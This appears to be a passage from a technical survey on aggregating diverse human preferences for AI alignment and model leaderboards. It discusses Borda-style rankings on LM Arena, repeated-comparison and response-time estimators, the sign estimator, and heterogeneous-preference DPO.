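Eric Maskin defends the Borda rule on related grounds in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2025). Arrow's condition requires the collective ranking of red and blue not to depend on where people place green. Maskin considers this too strict, because a voting rule that satisfies it cannot reflect how strongly people feel. Two people in the example place green between red and blue, which is some evidence that they strongly prefer red to blue. This argument is more convincing for an election with a fixed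 list of candidates than for sampled text. If a model produces several versions of green, red's lead over blue grows, although nobody's feelings have changed.

Other critics object that averages ignore who gains and who loses. Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, favours whichever of two responses with the same average utility distributes it more equally. Pooled data help little here, because the win rate is the same when people are indifferent as when they are evenly split between opposed camps. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person therefore cannot show which response a more egalitarian goal would favour, even in quite restricted models.

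Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) reject aggregating preferences as the basis for alignment in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. This would help with questions that voting settles badly, such as whether an assistant may deceive someone. But people also disagree about standards, so the aggregation problem remains. Halpern and colleagues similarly point out that when a model is trained on written principles, someone still has to combine different views on what the principles should be and resolve conflicts between them.

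### Public rankings of AI models

Visitors to LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site fits one Bradley–Terry model to the votes, and according to *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) it then converts the scores to the range of the Elo scale. The earlier bounds for the Borda rule therefore apply to its rankings. The guarantee is better if one model beats each of the others in direct votes. At β = 10, that model's average utility is at least a fifth of any other model's, so the head-to-head results are worth checking as well as the scores.

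LM Arena favours pairs that should most reduce the uncertainty in the scores, and such correlated pairing can remove the upper limit on the loss, as in the earlier chain of neighbouring responses. According to Haghtalab and colleagues, the site's published method corrects for this by weighting each vote by the inverse of the probability of showing that pair. A vote on a pair with a 0.1% chance of being shown counts ten times as much as a vote on a pair with a 1% chance. With enough votes, the weighted fit ranks models as if the site had shown every pair equally often, and the Borda rule's usual upper limit of K² applies again.

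The weights don't determine which models belong on the list, so adding several versions of one model can still change the order of the rest. *Leaderboard Hacking* also reports that the site has been criticized for giving unequal access to data through pre-release testing and for removing models without notice. Its own argument is that even an impartial leaderboard can be manipulated if it uses the Bradley–Terry model.

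Benchmarks with measurable errors can avoid part of the problem. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) compares forecasting models on 100 tasks and reports each model's average win rate, which is a Borda score. Because win rates ignore the size of the differences between models and change when new models are added, it also reports how much each model reduces the error of a fixed baseline. LM Arena's votes contain no comparable measure of how large the differences are.

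Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, reduce the disagreement that comes from pooling different tasks. Only 0.6% of the site's prompts are about the database language SQL, so the site would need around a million votes overall to get enough for a separate SQL ranking. Instead, they use up to 1.5 million votes on 130 models to train a language model that reads a prompt and outputs a Bradley–Terry score for each competing model. In predicting new votes, the best version's improvement over the single leaderboard was several times the single leaderboard's improvement over guessing.

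Frick and colleagues also built a router, which sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. In January 2025 it ranked first on the site with 1,389 points, 25 more than the best single model, which corresponds to winning about 54% of votes. This shows that the best model depends heavily on the prompt. The method still averages over people who enter the same prompt but disagree about the answers. To rank models for a whole set of prompts, they fit one Bradley–Terry model to the predicted win rates, which again gives a Borda ranking.

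Haghtalab and colleagues still use a single list but judge it by a different standard, assuming that a user tries the top few models and keeps the best. A list is locally stable if, for every k and every model outside the top k, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to all of the top k. In the example with two opposed camps, the Bradley–Terry ranking runs from a to f. It is not locally stable, because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all of the top three (a, b and c). Moving f into the top three would solve this.

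Their method builds the list in rounds, choosing each new group of models for the users whom the earlier choices serve badly. Its guarantee is weak, because the share of dissatisfied users for a complete ranking can be roughly 64/k, which is no restriction on a list of 20 models. The method does much better in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues ranked 20 leading models for simulated users whose preferences clustered around the site's 20 largest prompt categories. The Bradley–Terry ranking was unstable for the top five models at two of the three levels of diversity, and for the top four at one of them. The new rankings were stable in every case.

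The simulated users never made errors, and the clusters came from types of prompt, so the test does not show how much real users disagree. The method also requires control over which models each user compares, and the number of comparisons per user grows with k. LM Arena could not apply the method to its existing votes because the early release that Aiyer and Shao cite contains too few votes per user.

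## Collecting data that reveal how strongly people prefer

If each person answers only once, a population that is indifferent between X and Y looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposite preferences. Asking each person the same question twice distinguishes the two cases if their random errors are independent. Indifferent people give the same answer both times 50% of the time, while people who choose their favourite 99% of the time do so about 98% of the time.

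When each person makes only one comparison, no aggregation rule can avoid the loss of average utility described earlier. Reducing that loss requires either more information from each person or an assumption about how people disagree.

### What repeated answers reveal

A person who chooses X over Y with probability p has a utility gap of log(p/(1 − p))/β. The population's average utility gap is therefore an average of log-odds, but one answer per person reveals only the average of p.

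Aiyer and Shao work out how much more we learn by asking each person the same question n times. If a person chooses X with probability p, any particular sequence of answers with w choices of X has probability p^w·(1 − p)^(n − w), which is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. The data therefore determine the population averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ (the first n moments), but nothing else about how p varies from person to person. Log-odds are not a polynomial in p, so no fixed number of repeats determines their average exactly.

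Two answers per person may not even reveal which response is better. In an earlier example with β = 4.6, 18.7% of people prefer a to b by 1 and the rest prefer b to a by 0.1, so the vote splits evenly. Now swap the two names. In both versions, 30.5% of people choose a twice, 30.5% choose b twice and 39% choose each once. Yet a is better by 0.106 on average in the first version, and b is better by 0.106 in the second. A third answer separates them. In the first version, 23% of people choose a three times and 19% choose b three times, and in the second these figures are reversed. (When two comparisons per person were enough to identify the best response earlier, each person compared it with two different opponents.)

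### Turning repeats into an estimate

The simplest of Aiyer and Shao's successful methods starts from a series for the log-odds:

log(p/(1 − p)) = (p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …, where q = 1 − p.

If X wins w of a person's n comparisons, the method gives that person the score H(w) − H(n − w), where H(w) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/w is the w-th harmonic number and H(0) = 0. The expected score equals the first n terms of the series, and dividing the score by β estimates the utility gap. The scores for three comparisons are as follows.

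| Wins for X | Score | Estimated utility gap at β = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | −0.11 |
| 0 | −1.83 | −0.40 |

Three wins out of three count 3.7 times as much as two out of three, whereas they would count three times as much if the score rose in equal steps. This gives strong preferences some of the weight that they lose in a win rate. With two comparisons, the scores are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. These rise in equal steps, so the method ranks responses by win rate, as it does with one comparison.

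The estimate understates strong preferences because it leaves out the later terms of the series. The next table shows the method's results for the 18% example at β = 4.6, where a is better than b by 0.098 on average but wins only 49.6% of comparisons.

| Repeats per person | Expected estimate of a's lead in average utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.002 |
| 3 | −0.0005 |
| 4 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.029 |
| 50 | 0.076 |
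| 100 | 0.089 |

Four repeats are enough to rank option a first, but the estimate is so close to zero that an 80% chance of confirming its sign would require about 46,000 people, or 185,000 answers. With 50 repeats, the same chance would require about 200 people, or 10,000 answers. When preferences are strong, asking a few people many times can therefore require far fewer answers than asking many people a few times.

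This only works if the errors are independent. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, everyone's score is either H(n) or −H(n), and the method again ranks responses by win rate.

A second method asks each person the same question N times, where N is drawn at random. For every k up to N, the score gains 1/k if the first k answers all favour X, which happens with probability p^k, and loses 1/k if they all favour Y. The researcher divides each term by the probability that N is at least k, to make up for the occasions when the questions stop sooner. If N has no upper limit, the expected score equals the log-odds exactly. The researcher can also stop once a person has chosen each option at least once, because all later terms are zero. Aiyer and Shao call this a Russian roulette estimator, after a technique for estimating infinite sums.

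### How the number of repeats depends on β

Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/gap, where the gap is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking has to get right, and that no method can improve on this logarithmic growth. The obvious approach is to estimate each person's utility difference by maximum likelihood, limit it to the range from −1 to 1, and average the results, but this needs a number of repeats proportional to 1/gap². When someone's true utility difference is 1, random error can lower the estimate but cannot raise it, so the average is too low.

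These results treat β as fixed, but it matters a great deal in practice. With n repeats, the bias of the harmonic-number method is at most

2·σ(β)^(n+1) / (β·(n + 1)·(1 − σ(β))).

As β grows, σ(β) approaches 1 and the bound shrinks very slowly with n. The table shows how many repeats it takes to rank responses whose average utilities differ by at least 0.01, given an unlimited number of people. The method estimates each response's utility relative to a common reference response, so a bias below 0.005 in each estimate is enough.

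| β | Repeats that guarantee the right order with harmonic numbers | Fewest repeats that could work with any method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 3 |
| 2 | 31 | 3 |
| 4.6 | 328 | 7 |
| 10 | about 59,000 | 15 |

The middle column gives somewhat conservative estimates, since an exact calculation gives about 256 repeats at β = 4.6. The last column combines Aiyer and Shao's lower bound with the argument about swapped names. For very small gaps, the middle column grows roughly as e^β and the lower bound roughly as e^(β/2), so a better method may be possible.

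The random method has the same difficulty. Aiyer and Shao show that it needs only a constant number of questions per person on average, but the constant depends on β. In the version with no upper limit, the chance of continuing after each question must exceed σ(β), so the planned number of questions averages more than 1 + e^β. That is about 100 at β = 4.6 and 22,000 at β = 10. Stopping early reduces the number actually asked for people who are nearly indifferent, but not for those who always give the same answer.

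### Tests of repeated comparisons

Aiyer and Shao tested their methods on simulated choices with β = 1. In the first test, five AI models had fixed average utilities, with the third model's only 0.015 higher than the fourth's. In the most divided population, about a third of users preferred the third model by 1 and the rest preferred the fourth by 0.49. Assuming unlimited users, they increased the number of repeats in steps until each method ranked all five models correctly.

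| Method | Repeats needed, gap of 0.015 | Repeats needed, gap of 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of limited estimates | 512 | 24,576 |
| Harmonic numbers | 4 | 12 |
| Random number of questions | At most 4, average 1.8 | At most 12, average 2.2 |

One comparison per user was enough for all three methods when at most 70% of users belonged to the two opposed groups and the rest agreed that the third model was slightly better.

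For a more realistic test, the researchers sorted prompts from about 140,000 LM Arena votes into 30 clusters and fitted scores for five models in each cluster. They then adjusted the scores so that neighbouring models differed by 0.005 in average utility. At β = 1 and with the site's actual mix of prompts, one comparison per context again gave the right ranking, so differences between kinds of prompt did not by themselves make single comparisons misleading. Repeated comparisons were necessary only when the researchers made the problem hard by multiplying or dividing some clusters' weights by as much as five. The test leaves out disagreement between users who enter similar prompts, and a higher β would make the curve less straight.

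Even with enough repeats, ranking closely matched models takes a lot of data. In the hard version of the LM Arena test, with 32 repeats per context, the harmonic-number method ranked all five models correctly in 60% of simulations with 100,000 contexts and in 99.95% with a million contexts, or 32 million votes.

### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so the time they take contains information that their choice does not. Echenique and colleagues extract this information with the drift-diffusion model described earlier. The evidence starts at zero and moves at an average speed v, the utility gap, with random fluctuations. The person chooses X if the evidence reaches b first, which happens with probability σ(2b·v), and Y if it reaches −b first. Here 2b corresponds to β.

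Evidence that moves at speed v for an average time T covers an average distance of v·T. It ends at b or −b with the probabilities just given, so its average end point is b·tanh(b·v), and the average decision time is b·tanh(b·v)/v. The table applies this formula with b = 5, which corresponds to β = 10. One unit of time is how long the random fluctuations take to build up a variance of 1.

| Utility gap | Chance of choosing the better response | Average decision time |
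|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 92.4% | 17.0 |
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 9.9 |
| 1 | 99.995% | 5.0 |

Doubling the gap from 0.5 to 1 hardly changes the choices but halves the decision time. Response times are therefore most useful when choices provide the least information about how strongly people prefer one option to another.

To estimate the average utility gap, Echenique and colleagues record each choice as +1 or −1, multiply it by a weight that depends on the response time, and average the results. In the drift-diffusion model, a given person's choice and response time are independent. If that person's utility gap is v, their choices average tanh(b·v), so the weights must average v/tanh(b·v) for the product of the two averages to equal v. Echenique and colleagues prove that only one smooth weight function has this property for every v. With b = 5, this function gives a weight of 1.05 to an answer after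 4 units of time, 0.30 after 10, 0.065 after 20 and 0.003 after 40. Each weighted answer is a very rough estimate of one person's utility gap, but the average over the population is correct. One answer per person is enough, and developers don't need to know who gave it.

The weights depend on b, which Echenique and colleagues estimate from the fastest answers. The timing of these answers depends mainly on b, the amount of evidence a person needs before answering, and very little on preferences. With enough data, the method finds the response with the highest average utility, so its distortion is 1. In simulations, its error kept falling as the data grew, while a Bradley–Terry fit stopped improving even with the true value of b.

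Echenique and colleagues also tested the method on real decisions from an experiment by Amasino and colleagues, in which 98 participants made 13,793 choices between a smaller amount of money today and a larger amount after a delay of up to a year. They estimated how much each participant cared about the amount and the delay, and averaged the results to get a target. They then tried to recover the direction of this target from at most 5,000 anonymous choices. The response-time method reached a cosine similarity of about 0.998 (an error of about 3.6 degrees), while the choice-only method levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994 (about 6.5 degrees).

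The result is encouraging, but the choice-only method was already close. The researchers built the target from separate Bradley–Terry fits for each participant, which give more weight to participants who choose more consistently. If the participants had different boundaries, the target was not quite their average utility.

The method depends on several assumptions about timing:

- **A common boundary.** If some people wait for more evidence than others, the estimate of b approaches the lowest boundary in the population. Suppose the boundaries range from 2.5 to 5. A careful person's answer after 10 units of time should have a weight of 0.30, but the method would give it 0.007. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating b separately for each known group, such as users of the same interface, but one answer per person cannot reveal arbitrary differences between individuals.
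- **Honest timing.** The model has no place for interruptions, or for annotators who hurry because they are paid by the task. People who knew that speed counted could also answer quickly on purpose. With b = 5, answering after 4 units instead of 20 would multiply their influence by 16.
- **Reading time.** If everyone needs the same time to read before starting to decide, Echenique and colleagues can estimate this delay and subtract it. Delays that vary unpredictably are an open problem. They propose treating the effect of longer responses as an extra feature of the comparison, but reading two long answers may take far longer than choosing between them, so small errors in the reading time could swamp the signal.

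Echenique and colleagues note that standard preference datasets do not yet include response times, although they would be easy to record. Nobody can test the method on comparisons of chatbot answers until some datasets include them.

### Assuming that disagreement is symmetric

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, restrict how people can disagree instead of collecting extra data. They assume people's departures from the average utility are symmetric, so that for every person whose gap is above the average by some amount, another is below it by the same amount. The normal distributions that economists often use to model differences in taste satisfy this condition.

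If people's utility gaps are symmetric around their average, the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility. When the average gap is zero, each person with a gap of e is matched by a person with a gap of −e. Their probabilities of choosing X add up to 1, so the win rate is 50%. Raising everyone's gap by the same amount raises the win rate above 50%.

The standard fit can still give the wrong order, because it combines win rates against many different responses. Aouad and colleagues show how this happens when utility depends on a list of features and the feature differences are normally distributed. The fitted reward then points in the same direction as a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the average of P·(1 − P), where P is their chance of choosing the first response in a pair. Someone whose odds were always 60 to 40 would have a weight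 of 0.24, about 24 times that of someone whose odds were always 99 to 1.

The sign estimator changes only the loss. It selects the reward function that ranks the chosen response above the rejected one in as many comparisons as possible, regardless of the size of the reward gaps. With a separate score for each response and equal sampling, this is Kemeny's rule from voting theory. The loss jumps between two values, so it has no useful gradient. Aouad and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve that steepens during training. They warn that the usual convex substitutes, such as the logistic loss, would essentially bring back the standard method.

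The estimator recovers the order of the average utilities but not their scale. For rewards that are linear in the features, its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 "digital twins", which are language-model personas based on real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer over another for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a utility function to each persona, treated these functions as the truth and simulated choices from them. With 200,000 comparisons, the standard fit's direction was 63° from the true average and the sign estimator's was 41° from it. The standard fit ranked about 12–13% of pairs in the wrong order, compared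 with 8% for the sign estimator. The sign estimator also did better than dividing the personas into two, three or five groups and fitting a reward to each, even though the grouping method used information about which choices came from the same persona.

The personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method tolerates some departure from it. But two personas' choice probabilities for the same pair differed by only 10 percentage points on average, and real people may disagree more. The 41° error is still large, although some of it is probably sampling noise because each utility function had 2,880 parameters.

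The method fails when a small group cares much more than everyone else. In the 18% example at β = 4.6, most choices favour b, so the sign estimator ranks b first despite its lower average utility. The lower bound on distortion that applies to every rule still holds, because the symmetry assumption excludes the populations used to prove it.

### Asking every type of user

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* considers a developer who knows what types of user exist and can ask one member of each type about every pair. The developer can then train a policy directly, as in DPO, with a loss that leads to the best policy for the average reward. But this loss uses only the pairs on which all the types agree.

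An example with two types and β = 5 shows why unanimous answers are so informative. The first type prefers X by 0.6 and chooses it 95.3% of the time. The second prefers Y by 0.2 and chooses X 26.9% of the time. Both choose X in 25.6% of cases and both choose Y in 3.5%, which gives odds of 7.4 to 1. The logarithm of these odds is 2, which equals β times the sum of the two utility gaps, 5 × (0.6 − 0.2). The same holds for any number of types, because multiplying their odds adds their log-odds. Dividing the summed log-odds by the number of types gives the average exactly, which is 1 in this example. The pooled win rate of 61% would give log-odds of only 0.45.

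However, the developer discards all the other pairs, which make up 71% of the data in this example. With ten types, five like the first and five like the second, answers would be unanimous on only about one in 900 pairs. The paper proves that no loss of this direct kind can both reach the right policy and use the pairs on which types disagree. To use all the data, developers would have to train a separate reward model for each type, which takes more compute and storage.

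The paper also gives an approximate correction that needs less information. It adjusts DPO's objective to remove the leading part of the error, and requires only that each comparison come with a second one by the same user, which is much easier to arrange.

### Using the structure of preferences

Aiyer and Shao make no assumption about how a person's utility for one response relates to their utility for another. If utilities depend on known features, one comparison can provide information about others, so developers may need less data from each person.

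Under this assumption, even single comparisons can reveal the average if the two responses are similar enough. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2012 result of this kind by Fox and colleagues. The logistic curve is nearly straight close to zero, so the win rate there follows the average utility gap. In the earlier population with a 70% majority and a 30% minority, X won 60% of comparisons although Y was better on average. Suppose a developer found two responses that differ in the same way but only a tenth as much. The gaps would then be 0.035 and 0.1, and the first response would win 49.4% of comparisons, which correctly puts the second one ahead. Detecting such a small lead would take about 50,000 comparisons, and such a closely matched pair may be hard to find.

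Halpern and colleagues describe stronger results for two comparisons per person. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study people who follow the Bradley–Terry model, while Ge, Halpern, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026) study people who make no errors. In both cases, utilities are linear in the features, and two comparisons per person determine the whole distribution of preferences under mild conditions. A developer could then pursue any goal that depends on this distribution, including goals that favour equality. For example, Chidambaram and colleagues train a single policy to minimise the largest regret of any group.

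This is compatible with *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, which shows that comparisons alone can support only weighted averages of people's rewards, not goals such as max-min. Those goals depend on each person's zero point. A linear model fixes that point by assuming that a response with none of the features has zero utility for everyone.

Choosing the best of three responses also reveals more than choosing between two. Suppose half the population strongly prefers a to c and c to b, and the other half has the reverse preferences. Every pairwise win rate is 50%, as it would be if everyone were indifferent. But when people choose from all three, almost nobody picks c, whereas indifferent people would pick it a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, under suitable conditions, best-of-three choices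 identify the distribution of preferences almost completely.

Some developers may already have this kind of data, such as the rankings used to train InstructGPT, but the standard fitting method splits each ranking into pairs and so ignores which pairs came from the same ranking.

### Comparing the options

| Approach | Main assumptions | What it recovers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same comparison (Aiyer and Shao) | Independent errors and a common β | The ranking by average utility | A few repeats if β is near 1, possibly hundreds at 4.6 |
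| Recording response times (Echenique and colleagues) | The drift-diffusion model, a common boundary and honest timing | Average utility gaps | Timing software, but no extra answers |
| Sign estimator (Aouad and colleagues) | Symmetric disagreement | The ranking by average utility | A loss that is harder to optimise, but no extra data |
| Asking every type (*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*) | Known user types | The best policy for the average reward | Several answers per pair, most of them unused |
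| Two comparisons per person, or best of three (Halpern and colleagues) | Structured utilities, such as linear ones | The distribution of preferences | One more answer or a longer question |

Response times and annotator identifiers are the easiest data to add, because annotators do no extra work. A small set of repeated comparisons could then test the assumptions behind the timing method. If quick answers indicate strong preferences, people who answer quickly should also be more likely to make the same choice when they see the comparison again. If they aren't, a developer should not give quick answers extra weight.
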